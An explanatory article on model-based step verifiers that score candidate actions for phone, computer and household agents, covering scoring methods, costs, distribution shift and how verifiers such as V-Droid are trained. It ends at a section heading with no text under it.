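# Model-based verifiers that choose an agent's next step: how well they tell right actions from wrong ones, and what happens when the inputs change

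## What is a step verifier, and why let an agent choose among several actions?

A multimodal agent is an AI system that follows an instruction by acting on what it sees. Some agents operate a phone or computer by taking in a screenshot, then tapping, typing or scrolling. Others act in a home, usually a simulated one, and choose commands such as "go to the table" based on a camera image. In the simplest design, a single model looks at the image and names one action, which the agent executes. With a step verifier, the first model proposes several actions for the next step, a second model (the verifier) scores each one, and the agent executes only the highest-scoring one.

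The method is appealing partly because it leaves the first model's weights unchanged, so people can use it with large models they cannot retrain. But it depends on accurate scores. A verifier that cannot tell a right action from a plausible wrong one adds computation and may discard right actions.

### The agent loop

At each step the agent has the instruction, the current image and a history of its past actions. A model called the policy turns these into an action. An action has a type and usually an argument. For example, a tap needs a point on the screen, typing needs a string, and scrolling needs a direction. *Look Before You Leap* (Wanyan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical set of actions for a phone: click, long press, type, scroll, home, back and done. The agent chooses "done" to stop, and it can get that decision wrong too. After each action, the agent receives an image of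 the updated screen, and the loop repeats until the agent stops or reaches its step limit.

Household agents work the same way but choose from different commands. In *Think Twice, Act Once* (Singhi, Bialas and colleagues, 2026), the policy chooses commands such as "navigate to the table" or "pick up the apple", and a separate controller, assumed to be perfect, moves the robot. The camera shows only what is in front of the robot, so the policy has to infer the rest of the house from its history.

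One wrong step can make the whole task fail. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) describes an agent that opened an export dialog, correctly chose the PNG format, and then went to click "Save" without entering the required file name. Wanyan and colleagues describe a worse case, in which an agent told to rename an audio file was about to tap the delete button. Even a policy that gets 95% of its steps right completes a 20-step task only about 36% of the time (0.95^20) if its errors are independent and never repaired. Real agents recover from some mistakes, so this is a rough guide, but it explains the interest in fixing single steps.

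### Four taps on a booking page

In an invented example, an agent is given the instruction "Find a hotel in Lisbon, checking in on 12 June." It has already typed the destination and opened the calendar, which shows May and June side by side. The check-in field still holds the site's default, 5 June. The policy might propose any of four taps from this screen.

| Tap | Where it lands | What would happen | Verdict |
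|---|---|---|---|
| A | The "Search" button | The site looks for rooms from 5 June | Wrong, and easy to miss later |
| B | The 12 under June | The check-in date becomes 12 June | Right |
| C | The 12 under May | The check-in date becomes 12 May | Wrong |
| D | The arrow for later months | July and August replace May and June | Wrong, but easy to undo |

Suppose the policy gives tap A a probability of 45%, B 25%, C 20% and D 10%, and A is wrong. A is still its greedy action, the one it would take without sampling alternatives. *Bel* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar mistake in a recorded step on a travel page, where the policy's greedy action was to tap "Search" while the destination was still set to Beijing instead of Rome.

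Sampling means drawing actions at random according to those probabilities, so less likely actions sometimes appear too. Each action proposed for the step is a candidate action, and the agent executes only one of them. Coverage is the probability that at least one of the N candidates is right. For a single step with independent samples, it equals 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the chance that one sample is right. If p is 25%, eight samples include tap B about 90% of the time, even though the greedy action is always a different one. If p is zero, the right action is never among the candidates, so neither more sampling nor a verifier can help.

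A step verifier is a model that scores a single candidate action in its context. The simplest way to use one is best-of-N, which samples N candidates, scores them all and executes the one with the highest score. *DiVeR* (2026) describes the same rule for robots, where each candidate is a short sequence of movements. If the verifier gives A, B, C and D scores of 0.40, 0.85, 0.55 and 0.15, the agent taps B and the date is set. Fan and colleagues use a more cautious override rule, which keeps the greedy action unless its score falls below a threshold and another candidate leads it by a set margin. With a threshold of 0.5 and a margin of 0.2, the agent would still switch from A, the greedy action, to B. If A had scored 0.60, the agent would have kept A and made the mistake.

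*SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), a work on text-only coding agents, defines an action's ideal score as the chance that the task succeeds if the agent takes that action now and then carries on as usual. Nobody can observe this chance at the moment of choice, so the verifier estimates it. The definition also shows that "right or wrong" is a simplification, because some wrong actions do more harm than others. Tap D does nothing useful, but an agent that notices can go back and still finish, whereas tap A may lose the booking. Some steps therefore deserve far more checking than others, and *SWE-VERIFIER* calls a step "critical" only when the expected gain justifies the extra samples and scoring.

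### Judging a step or judging a whole run

An outcome verifier judges whether a finished run achieved the task. It can also choose among several options, but each option is a complete attempt. In *Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling* (2026), the agents make ten attempts at each task in AndroidWorld, a benchmark of tasks on an emulated phone, and the verifier picks the attempt it rates best.

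The outcome verifier has better evidence, since the final screen usually shows the dates the agent ended up with. But it needs the agent to complete the task ten times from the same starting point. On an emulator, that only takes extra time and compute, but on a real hotel account, ten completed runs could mean ten reservations. A step verifier works within one run and can stop a wrong action before the agent takes it, but it has to judge that action without seeing how the run ends.

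A judgement of a single step and a judgement of the whole run can also differ and both be correct. If the agent taps the arrow, notices the mistake, goes back and books the right night, the run succeeds even though one step was wrong. A verifier that grades finished runs well may therefore not be good at choosing the next tap. Much of the literature uses "verifier" for both jobs. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues), for example, defines a verifier as any function that takes a task and a stretch of agent behaviour and returns a score, possibly with written feedback.

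### Before the tap or after it

A step verifier can score an action before or after the agent executes it, and these tasks differ more than they might seem to.

A verifier judges an action before it is executed, so it has to predict the result. Wanyan and colleagues' critic describes the screenshot, speculates about the action's likely result, and only then judges the action. *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents* (2026) similarly prompts the model to simulate the interface and predict the consequences of the proposed tap, which is marked on the screenshot. The prediction is easy for tap C once the verifier has read the month above the number, but for an unlabelled icon in an unfamiliar app it may be little better than a guess.

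After the agent acts, the verifier can compare the old screen with the new one. *VisCritic* (Qian, 2026) trains a model to do this. Its motivating example is an agent that hits "Share" instead of "Order", where an unexpected pop-up reveals the error. In the booking example, the check-in field would now show 12 May. Qian recommends this mode as the default because it relies on real screenshots. To score several candidate actions in advance, the same system needs another model to generate the screen each action would produce.

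If the verifier waits until the agent has acted, it can score the result of only one candidate, unless the environment can be copied or rewound. A low score can then trigger a retry or a step back, but it can't be used to choose among alternatives. Some actions, such as payments and deletions, may not allow a step back. Choosing the next step from several candidates therefore nearly always means scoring them before execution, when the verifier has to predict their results.

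### Why selection might work

One premise behind selection is coverage, meaning that the right action is often among the samples even when the policy's greedy choice is wrong. On household tasks, Singhi and colleagues found at least one right action among ten candidates in 89% of cases. OpenAI's o3 model judged which actions were right, because no answer key exists. Choosing among those candidates could therefore yield a right action in at most 89% of cases, and a verifier may fall short of that limit. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of repeated sampling in text-only tasks, found that extra samples improve results when a program can check the answers automatically, but do so much less reliably when another model has to pick.

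The other premise is that checking an action is easier than proposing one. Dai, Jiang and colleagues (2026) treat this as intuitive in *V-Droid*, whose phone agent scores the actions available on each screen. The premise plainly holds for some problems, such as sudoku, where checking a completed grid takes much less time than solving it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, point out that the phrase "generation-verification gap" covers at least three different things. In computation, checking a solution can take provably less work than finding one, if standard conjectures hold. With facts, recognising a name is easier than recalling it. In matters of taste, people can recognise great prose that they couldn't write.

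It is unclear which of these a tap on a booking page resembles. Telling June from May requires reading the screen, and the verifier has an advantage there because the mark on the screen shows where to look. Predicting whether "Search" will discard an unsaved date requires knowledge of the site, and a verifier unfamiliar with the site has no advantage over the policy. The error analysis in *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) reports both kinds of failure. Its critic sometimes lacked knowledge of the correct menu and mistook a wrong path for the intended procedure. At other times it misread the screenshot, in one case mistaking a later date for an earlier one.

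There is also a theoretical objection. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) notes that when a question has many right answers, producing one can be easier than checking one, because the producer needs only a single clear case while the checker must also judge borderline ones. This can apply to screen tasks, which often have several good routes. The same paper argues that picking the right answer from a list is easier than judging an answer in isolation. This favours selection, because the verifier only needs to score tap B above the other three, even if its absolute scores are inaccurate.

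*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests the premise by measuring the gap between the average quality of a model's answers before and after filtering or reweighting them by a verifier's scores. If quality doesn't rise, the verifier contributed nothing. In the paper's text-only experiments, small models that graded their own answers mostly showed no gain, and on some kinds of task most models showed none. But in *Hard2Verify* (2025), which covers advanced mathematics, models mostly checked steps better than they produced them. Neither paper involves a screen or a camera. The gap depends on the task and on the pairing of proposer and checker, so the premise needs to be tested in each domain.

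### From mathematics answers to agent steps

The method came from work on school math problems. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) sampled 100 solutions to each problem, labelled each solution by whether its final answer was correct, and trained a verifier on those labels. At test time, they used the solution the verifier scored highest. They recognized that a solution could reach the correct answer by faulty reasoning and still be labelled correct.

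Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, dealt with that by paying people to label every line of a solution as positive, negative or neutral. A model trained on such labels to score each step is called a process reward model. However, they multiplied the step scores together and used the product to choose among complete solutions, rather than using the scores to choose each next step.

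*Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extended model-based judging to web and phone agents. Its evaluators could grade a whole run or classify each step as completing the task, making progress or contributing nothing. The grades triggered a second attempt or filtered training data. Critics that judge an action before it is executed, such as that of Wanyan and colleagues, followed in 2025, and by 2026 several groups were using verifiers to choose single actions for phones, browsers and robots. This is harder than checking mathematics, where the verifier can read the full solution and there is no consequence if it works slowly or the solver starts again. An agent sees only part of its environment, and each action changes what it can do next.

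### Prompted judges, trained verifiers and distribution shift

A step verifier can be a prompted judge or a trained verifier. A prompted judge is a general model that works from instructions alone. For example, it may be given the task and the screen with a tap marked on it, and told to judge whether the tap is the right next step. A trained verifier is a model fine-tuned on labelled examples of right and wrong steps. A prompted judge can be used immediately, but a trained verifier needs data that includes wrong steps, and Singhi and colleagues observe that collections of household demonstrations usually contain only successes.

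Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs on which a verifier was trained or tuned and those it receives in use. For example, a verifier trained on English-language phone apps may be used on a Japanese desktop site. The wording of a request may also change while the goal stays the same. Singhi and colleagues give the example of an agent that reliably fetches "a banana" but fails when asked for "a yellow curved fruit". A change of policy, the agent that proposes the actions, matters too. A verifier trained on a clumsy agent's mistakes, such as taps on empty space, has had little training on the mistakes of a better agent, such as tapping the 12 under the wrong month in a calendar.

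A shift in inputs can affect a prompted judge even though it has no step-labelled training set for those inputs to depart from. Its general training covered some kinds of screen much more thoroughly than others, though outsiders can rarely tell which. People also chose its wording and cut-offs by looking at particular data. Fan and colleagues train nothing, but they used one development set of phone tasks both to pick their two thresholds and to decide which of the model's answers would count as the score. On a hotel site unlike anything in that set, the model may still rank tap B first but give lower scores to every action. An override threshold of 0.5 would then no longer mean what it did on the development set.

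## How does a model turn a candidate action into a score?

In the booking example, tap B scored 0.85 and tap C scored 0.55. The model that produces such scores normally outputs text. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each token it computes a probability for every token it could write. A scoring method can use those probabilities directly, or it can let the model write an answer and convert the words into a number. Each method discards part of what the model computed, so the same model can give two taps clearly different scores under one method and equal scores under another.

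### The probability of "Yes"

The cheapest method asks whether one proposed tap is the right next step and reads the probability that the reply begins with "Yes". *Generative Verifiers* (2024) uses this score to rank solutions to text-only problems. Some probability usually goes to tokens other than "Yes" and "No", so a common variant compares only those two:

score = p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No))

Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.68 and "No" 0.12 for tap B. The score is 0.68 / (0.68 + 0.12) = 0.85. For tap C, probabilities of 0.44 and 0.36 give a score of 0.55. If the model had written only its more likely verdict, both taps would have received "Yes", and the agent would have had no basis for choosing between them.

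Two of the judges that Fan and colleagues use for comparison score actions this way, one by the probability of "Yes" and the other by the probability of "Correct". Their own method calls Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each possible answer to a question. These probabilities vary slightly from call to call. When the team scored 10,319 candidate clicks twice, the two scores differed by 0.04 on average. A difference of that size would not reverse the ranking of taps B and C, but it could reverse the ranking of actions with closer scores.

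The model has to answer before it writes any reasoning. It may still be able to tell June from May, but it can't first write out what "Search" will do with an unsaved date. The method also requires token probabilities, which some companies withhold.

### A number the model writes

Any model can write down a number, so the prompt can simply ask for the probability, from 0 to 100, that the tap is right:

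score = written number / 100

Fan and colleagues prompt one of their judges, the large open model Qwen3-VL-235B, this way. In the booking example, the model might write 40 for tap A, 85 for both B and C, and 15 for D. Ties like this can occur because models tend to reuse a few familiar values out of the 101 on the scale.

Shorter scales make tied scores more common. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a judge on pairs of finished runs, one successful and one failed, by text-only agents working at a command line. The judge gave each run a single score, and the two scores were the same 27% of the time.

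### Several written verdicts, averaged

The verifier of Singhi and colleagues writes its reasoning first and its verdict last. When a household agent had to fetch a sports object and proposed picking up a sponge, the verifier wrote that a sponge was the wrong kind of object and ended with "no". A "yes" counts as 1 and a "no" as 0. Because the reasoning varies from sample to sample, the verifier judges each candidate M times and averages the verdicts v:

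score = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_M) / M

With M = 5, four "yes" verdicts for tap B and three for tap C give scores of 0.8 and 0.6. The only other possible scores are 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 1, so ties remain common. Suppose all verdicts are independent, and each is "yes" with probability 0.85 for B and 0.55 for C. The two taps then tie just over half the time with one verdict per tap, and about 16% of the time with five. Even with five, C scores higher than B about 7% of the time.

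Averaging helps only with errors that vary between samples. If the model misreads the month every time, all five verdicts will be wrong. The method's advantage is that it combines written reasoning with a graded score and needs no access to token probabilities.

### The expected value over a scale

A prompt can also ask for a mark on a scale while the program reads the probability of every possible mark. The score is the average mark, weighted by those probabilities. For a scale with G levels:

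score = 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + … + G × p(G)

On a scale from 1 to 5, the model might produce these probabilities for the two taps on a 12:

| | p(1) | p(2) | p(3) | p(4) | p(5) | Most likely mark | Expected mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tap B (12 June) | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 4 | 4.40 |
| Tap C (12 May) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 4 | 3.20 |

A judge that writes its most likely mark gives both taps a 4, but their expected marks, rescaled from 1–5 to 0–1, are 0.85 and 0.55. *TrustJudge* (2025) argues formally that keeping only the most likely mark loses information, because different distributions can share the same one.

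In general text judging, *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that taking the most likely mark produced more ties than any other method tested. It also found that using the expected value instead often makes little difference after a model has written out its reasoning, because the probabilities concentrate on one mark and the expected value barely differs from the mark the model would have written. The expected value also omits the model's uncertainty, so an action with a certain 3 and an action split evenly between 1 and 5 both score 3.

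### Finer scales, repetition and separate criteria

Kwok and colleagues build a complete method on the expected value, without any training. Their prompt contains a task, two finished runs and one criterion, and asks for a mark from 1 to 20 for each run. Letters stand in for the numbers so that the program can read a probability for each level. The method then averages over K repetitions and C criteria:

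R = (1 / CK) × Σ_c Σ_k Σ_g p(v_g | task, criterion c, run) × φ(v_g)

Here v_g is one of the G letters and φ(v_g) is its numerical value. The three criteria for command-line work are whether the run meets every requirement, whether its output has the expected form, and whether the logs are free of signs of failure.

Kwok and colleagues measure pairwise accuracy, which is how often a successful run scores above a failed run at the same task. Guessing would give 50%. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the verifier on the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench V2, increasing the number of score levels from 1 to 20 raised accuracy from 73.1% to 77.5%. Increasing the number of repetitions from 1 to 16 raised it from 74.7% to 77.5%. Each of the three criteria alone gave between 75.2% and 76.4%, and all three together gave 78.3%. The gains are steady but modest, and most of the verifier's errors remain.

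The comparison with ordinary judges counts ties as failures, which overstates the improvement for an agent that must choose even when scores tie. The team scored one pair of runs 100 times. An ordinary judge, writing a mark from 1 to 5, scored the successful run higher 12 times and tied the runs 88 times. The expected value on the same scale put the successful run ahead 69 times and behind 31 times, and with 20 levels the split was 77 to 23. Breaking the ordinary judge's ties with a coin toss would have given about 56 correct choices, so the useful improvement on this pair was from 56 to 77, rather than from 12 to 77.

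In another of the paper's tests, the whole gain may come from breaking ties. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 does not expose its token probabilities, so the team passed its written reasoning to Gemini 2.5 Flash and read that model's probabilities instead. Pairwise accuracy rose from 74.9% to 80.1%, while ties fell from 10.9% to zero. Breaking the ties at random would have raised the accuracy of GPT-5.5's written scores to about 80.4%.

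The method did better on pairs of robot videos, its main visual test. The open model Qwen 3.6 35B identified the video showing more progress in 70.8% of pairs when it wrote out its scores. Using expected values instead raised this to 81.5% with one evaluation and 87.4% with eight. The best reward model trained on robot data reached 81.4%. In the same experiments, the probability of "True", which is similar to the "Yes" score, tended to reach 1.0 almost as soon as a robot began its task, so it could not rise further as the robot made progress.

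### Which of these results concern single steps?

All the accuracy figures above come from comparing whole runs, or videos of them. The paper's main results for task success, which use the model as an outcome verifier, do too.

| Benchmark | Average single attempt | Attempt the verifier picked | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench V2, five attempts | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair), three attempts | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% |

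The verifier captured about 38% of the possible improvement on the first benchmark and 25% on the second. The software attempts came from three models, the best of which solved 76.8% on its own, so the gain over that model was 1.4 points. When Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) first posted the method in April, they reported a pairwise accuracy of 78.9% and a rise in Terminal-Bench success from 81.8% to 86.4%, both also for whole runs.

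One smaller experiment tested single steps, with the verifier choosing each next action of a text-only agent. On TauBench, which simulates customer service, success rose from 48.7% with one candidate per step to 54.0% with three and 55.7% with nine. On Terminal-Bench, it rose from 49.8% to 54.3%. These results show that choosing steps with this kind of score can help an agent finish more tasks, but not how often the verifier ranked a right action above a wrong one. The 78% pairwise accuracy on finished runs cannot be used as an estimate of that, because finished runs provide better evidence.

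### Judging candidates together

The scores so far can all come from pointwise judging, in which the model considers each action alone. In listwise judging, the model receives every candidate in one prompt and names the best:

choice = judge(instruction, history, screen, {A, B, C, D})

For the booking page, the output would be the single letter B. Direct comparison is attractive here because seeing B and C side by side draws attention to the month, which is their only difference. But the output doesn't show how good B is. The judge would still pick one of the four taps if all of them were wrong, and an override rule would have no score to use for the greedy action.

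The choice can also depend on the order of the list. Suppose a judge picks B when B is in one of the first three positions but picks C when B is last. A single call may then pick the wrong tap because of the order. Making four calls instead of one, and rotating the list each time, would give B three votes out of four, a score of 0.75. Shuffling the list before a single call keeps any one action, such as the greedy one, from always benefiting from its position, but each choice still depends on the shuffle.

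Pairwise judging takes two candidates at a time. Kwok and colleagues turn a pair of scores into a probability of winning:

P(B beats C) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of B − score of C))

With scores of 0.85 and 0.55, the result is 0.57. Adding up each candidate's results against several opponents produces a ranking. The method begins with a ring of comparisons in which each candidate appears once in the first position and once in the second, to offset any preference for either position.

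*Mid-Harness* (Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) compared the three formats directly. Its agents read text and type commands in a terminal, so the results apply only by analogy to agents that use screens. An open model called TMAX-9B proposed eight commands at each step and also judged them. The team ran each of the 98 tasks three times.

| Judging format | Judge calls per step | Judge's output per run, in tokens | Runs that succeeded |
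|---|---|---|---|
| No judge, one command sampled | 0 | 0 | 50.0% |
| Listwise | 1 | 600 | 51.0% |
| Pointwise | 8 | 7,000 | 52.4% |
| Pairwise | 22–25 | 125,700 | 54.8% |

In the pairwise format, the judge scores each of two commands from 1 to 10 and names a winner, and a win counts for more when the scores are further apart. This format had the best result, but the evidence for its lead is weak. The 95% confidence interval for its gain over the agent without a judge runs from −0.7 to +10.2 percentage points, and the differences between formats are smaller than that gain.

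Changing the judge had a much larger effect. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol chose from the same model's proposals in the listwise format, success reached 68.0%. So the right commands were often among the eight candidates, but TMAX-9B usually failed to pick them. Doubling the candidates from four to eight raised TMAX-9B's listwise result by less than two points.

Kang and colleagues then trained a copy of TMAX-9B on GPT-5.6 Sol's pairwise judgements, which raised success to 57.1%. Another model reviewed the remaining disagreements with GPT-5.6 Sol and classified the clear errors. About two-thirds concerned what a command would do or whether it could run in the current environment. As with predicting what a tap will do, the verifier needs knowledge of the environment that a scoring formula cannot supply.

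### The number of model calls

Proposing N candidates takes N calls to the policy. Judging each one M times takes N × M more, so the total for one step is:

N + N × M = N(M + 1)

Four taps with five verdicts each therefore require 24 calls. Singhi and colleagues use N = 16 and M = 5, which requires 96 calls per step, or 1,920 over a 20-step task. Many of the calls can run at the same time, so the delay grows much more slowly than the number of calls, although the total computation is not reduced. They measured delays of 3 seconds for a single greedy action, 5 seconds for 24 calls and 8 seconds for 96.

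Reading the probability of "Yes" takes only one judging call per candidate, so the total falls to 2N calls. Removing duplicate candidates lowers it further. Fan and colleagues draw eight samples plus the greedy action, then merge actions that are of the same type, land in the same cell of a 100-by-100 grid, and have the same text or direction, if any. This leaves an average of 4.7 candidates to score.

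Comparing every pair takes N(N − 1)/2 calls, or 28 for eight candidates. Kwok and colleagues reduce this by first running the ring of comparisons, then comparing every candidate only with the few leaders. With eight candidates and four leaders, Kang and colleagues needed 22 to 25 calls, saving only three to six. The method saves more with larger sets. When choosing among 20 finished terminal runs per task, Kwok and colleagues reached 65.8% success with a single leader and 2,570 comparisons across the benchmark, versus 67.4% with 13,111 comparisons when they compared every pair.

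When Kang and colleagues' pairwise judge wrote only the letter of the better command, the agent's total token use fell by about 21% and success rose slightly, from 54.8% to 56.1%. The same change lowered success for the smaller and larger versions of the model. Generating five replies per pair instead of one made the trained judge's output five times as long, and success fell from 57.1% to 53.4%. That drop could be chance, but the extra replies showed no benefit.

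### What goes into the prompt

A score depends on everything the judge receives, so distribution shift can enter through any part of the prompt.

The score can depend on both the instruction and the wording of the question put to the judge. "Checking in on 12 June" matches the label on the calendar, whereas "the twelfth of next month" also requires knowing today's date. Fan and colleagues ask the judge whether an action is correct and whether the mark drawn on the screenshot lands on the intended element. Tap C could pass the second test because it lands on a 12, but still be the wrong step.

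The form of the history varies even within a single study. Some of Fan and colleagues' test sets list the past actions, some give only the word "None" as the history, and others include no history. Singhi and colleagues give their verifier all the previous actions but only the current image, so if the agent saw an apple three rooms ago, the verifier has to infer that from the list of commands. Kang and colleagues cut the history to 8,000 characters in some experiments, so the judge may lack the early steps of a long task.

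Fan and colleagues shrink each screenshot so that its longer side is at most 1,568 pixels. A phone screenshot may lose little detail, but on a desktop display 3,840 pixels wide, a 24-pixel icon shrinks to about 10 pixels.

Policies may write the same tap in different notations, such as a pair of coordinates or the name of a button. Before scoring two new policies in live tests, Fan and colleagues converted the policies' actions to the notation used in the earlier recorded tests. Without such a conversion, a judge might score two identical taps differently.

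The most debatable input to a verifier is the policy's reasoning. Singhi and colleagues' verifier reads the policy's explanation along with each action. When they trained a version without the camera image, average success stayed at 71% on one household benchmark and fell only from 49% to 47.5% on another. They suggest that the explanation already describes the scene. If so, the verifier may be relying on that description, and an error in it, such as calling an armchair a sofa, can affect the score. A new policy with a different style of explanation would also change the verifier's input, even in the same room with the same task. Kang and colleagues show the judge only the commands. This removes one way for the policy's errors to spread, but the judge then has to infer the purpose of each command.

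## How is a verifier trained to tell right steps from wrong ones?

Examples of right actions are plentiful, because researchers have published large collections of recordings of people doing tasks on phones, websites and desktops. But *OS-Oracle* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) points out that almost all the steps in these recordings are correct. A verifier trained only on them could approve every action and almost never be penalized in training.

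Agents' own runs contain many mistakes, but developers have to identify them. They could label every step by whether the run succeeded, much as Cobbe and colleagues labelled math solutions. Wu and colleagues reject this method because successful runs often include redundant steps and it is hard to tell which step caused a failure. Developers therefore produce wrong actions in other ways, and the method they choose affects which mistakes the verifier can later catch.

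### Sources of wrong actions

The easiest source of wrong actions is the rest of the screen. If the person in the recording tapped the 12 under June, every other button and date on the page can serve as a wrong action. *GUI-Actor* (2025), which trains a small model to check where a click lands, takes its wrong points from other labelled elements on the same screenshot or from random places outside the right one. Most of these examples are easy to reject. If the booking page has 80 things to tap, a harder example such as tap C, the 12 under May, comes up only about once in 80 random draws. A few of the "wrong" actions may be right, because another button can lead to the same place.

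Developers can get harder examples by running a policy on the recorded screens and keeping the wrong actions it picks. The invented policy from the booking example picks a wrong tap 75% of the time. Tap A would make up 60% of those wrong taps and tap C 27%, so the training data would concentrate on the mistakes this policy actually makes. Wanyan and colleagues collect wrong actions this way, as do Wang, Fu and colleagues (2026) in *GAIA*.

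Both teams find the failures by comparing the policy's action with the recorded one, which produces some false labels. Wang and colleagues show a case where tapping an app's Back icon and using the phone's own Back command count as different actions, although both do the same thing. Their rule can also be too lenient, since it accepts any click within 14% of the screen's size from the recorded point. A calendar that fills the width of a phone has seven columns, each about 14% wide, so a tap on the edge of a neighbouring date could be labelled right.

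Wanyan and colleagues try to remove false labels by asking OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge each action and keeping only the examples where its judgement matches the rule's label. Without this filter, their critic's accuracy fell by two points on new instructions and by four on new apps. The filter probably also discards some correctly labelled mistakes, because GPT-4o doesn't recognise every mistake.

In *Mobile-Agent-v3* (2025), a critic instead judges each action in hindsight, using the screens from before and after it. The critic removes wrong steps from otherwise successful runs to clean the agent's own training data, but hindsight labels could also train a verifier that has to judge actions before they are taken.

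The remaining option is to construct errors deliberately. Wu and colleagues use rules to turn recorded steps into four kinds of mistake:

- An action that ignores the state of the screen, such as typing before selecting the text field or scrolling again at the bottom of a page.
- A failure to go back after reaching an unexpected screen.
- Stopping too early, or continuing after the task is finished.
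- Tapping the wrong element.

*A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents* extends the list to 12 kinds of error, including clicking "Sign Up" instead of "Log In". Singhi and colleagues train their household verifier partly on synthetic failures. Constructed errors can cover rare, serious mistakes that a policy's samples might never include, but somebody has to think of each kind first.

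### V-Droid's list of possible actions

V-Droid, the phone agent that Dai and colleagues released in 2025 and published at MobiCom 2026, uses a program to generate candidate actions rather than sampling them from a policy. The program reads Android's accessibility data, a text description of the screen designed for tools such as screen readers, and lists every element that a user can click, long-press, scroll or edit. It then adds six actions that are always possible: opening an app, waiting, going to the home screen, going back, declaring the task complete and answering the user's question. An average step has about 50 candidates.

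When a program lists the possible actions, the right one is missing only if the accessibility data omits the element or the program doesn't support that type of action. In the booking example, tap B would be on the list even if a policy would never propose it.

V-Droid can't list every possible string an agent might type, so it lists "type text into this field" with the text left blank, and the verifier scores that action. If the action scores highest, another language model fills in the text. The verifier therefore can't catch a misspelled city or a wrong amount, because it scores the action before the text is written.

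Each candidate action gets its own prompt, which contains the goal, a summary of earlier steps and the description of the screen. The prompt ends by asking whether the action would help complete the task. The verifier is Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B with a small added layer that converts the probabilities of its first output token into a score. It writes no reasoning, so it can score many candidates in one batch. The prompts are also nearly identical up to the final question, so the computer can process the shared part once and reuse the result. On a single consumer graphics card, this reuse cut the time per decision from 7.8 seconds to 1.0 second.

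### A loss that compares two actions

At each recorded step, V-Droid's training data pairs the right action with every other action on the list. The training then minimises this loss for each pair:

loss = −log σ(score of right action − score of wrong action), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

The function σ turns a difference between scores into a number between 0 and 1. The loss is near zero when the right action scores much higher than the wrong one, and large when it scores lower. For example, a partly trained verifier might give tap B, the right action, a score of 1.0, and taps A, C and D scores of 2.0, 0.5 and −2.0.

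| Pair | Difference | σ | Loss | Push on the gap (1 − σ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B against A ("Search") | −1.0 | 0.27 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| B against C (12 May) | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| B against D (the arrow) | 3.0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The last column is the slope of the loss, which determines how strongly the next update pushes to widen the gap. Most of the push is toward raising B above A, the pair the verifier ranks in the wrong order. The pair with D has almost no effect because the verifier already ranks it correctly by a wide margin.

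The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to all four scores would leave every number in the table unchanged. V-Droid executes the action with the highest score, so it doesn't need the scores to have a fixed level. An override rule does need one, and a threshold of 0.5 would be meaningless until someone had calibrated the scores on separate data.

Wu and colleagues reject pairwise judging because, like listwise judging, it picks a best action even when all the actions are useless. V-Droid avoids part of this problem because it compares actions only during training and scores each one separately when choosing a step. But its loss does not train it to give every action a low score when all of them are bad.

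Pairing also increases the number of training examples. A step with 50 candidates yields 49 pairs, and about 1,100 labelled steps yielded roughly 55,000 pairs. The 49 pairs from one step share a screen and a right action, so they are far from independent and contain less information than 49 separately recorded steps would.

### Pairs that teach recovery

Recordings of correct runs never show what to do after a mistake. Dai and colleagues therefore create extra training pairs from screens that an agent reaches by taking a wrong action. The right action on such a screen undoes the mistake, for example by going back after opening the wrong page or clearing a field after typing the wrong text. They pair this action with each of the other actions.

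Wrong screens far outnumber right ones, since every step has one labelled right action and dozens of wrong ones. When the team trained on too many recovery pairs from these wrong screens, the agent kept going back repeatedly. This is probably because "back" is the right action in so many of these pairs that a model can reduce its loss by scoring it highly everywhere, even when nothing has gone wrong. The team kept a random sample of the pairs, which made up about 2.5% of the training set. With this sample included, success on AndroidWorld rose from 52.2% to 59.5%, and the average run grew from 10.3 to 11.6 steps.

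The undo rule is an approximation. After tap D on the booking page, the phone's Back command might close the calendar or leave the site. Tapping the arrow that points the other way would be a better correction.

### Four rounds of labelling

In the first round, people picked the right action from V-Droid's list at every step. This took about four minutes per task and five hours in total, and produced 9,000 pairs. In later rounds, the partly trained agent attempted new tasks and people corrected its mistakes, which reduced the work to about one minute per task. The data grew to 27,000 pairs, then 55,000, then 110,000, covering more than 90 apps.

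To avoid checking every step, the annotators needed a sign that the agent had probably made a mistake. Dai and colleagues used the entropy of the scores, a measure of how evenly they are spread over the candidates:

entropy = −Σ (score × log score)

Suppose the scores for the four taps on the booking page add up to 1. Scores of 0.94, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.02 give an entropy of about 0.29, while scores of 0.40, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.10 give about 1.25, close to the maximum of 1.39 for four candidates. High entropy means that no action scores far above the rest, and an annotator should look at that step.

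Entropy was a useful warning of mistakes only once the verifier was reasonably good. The team split steps from new tasks into low-entropy and high-entropy halves at the median. After training on 27,000 pairs, the agent chose correctly on 22% of the low-entropy steps and 20% of the high-entropy ones. After 110,000 pairs, it chose correctly on 80% and 38%. Even then, an annotator who checked only the high-entropy half would have missed about a quarter of all the mistakes.

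### How well V-Droid performed

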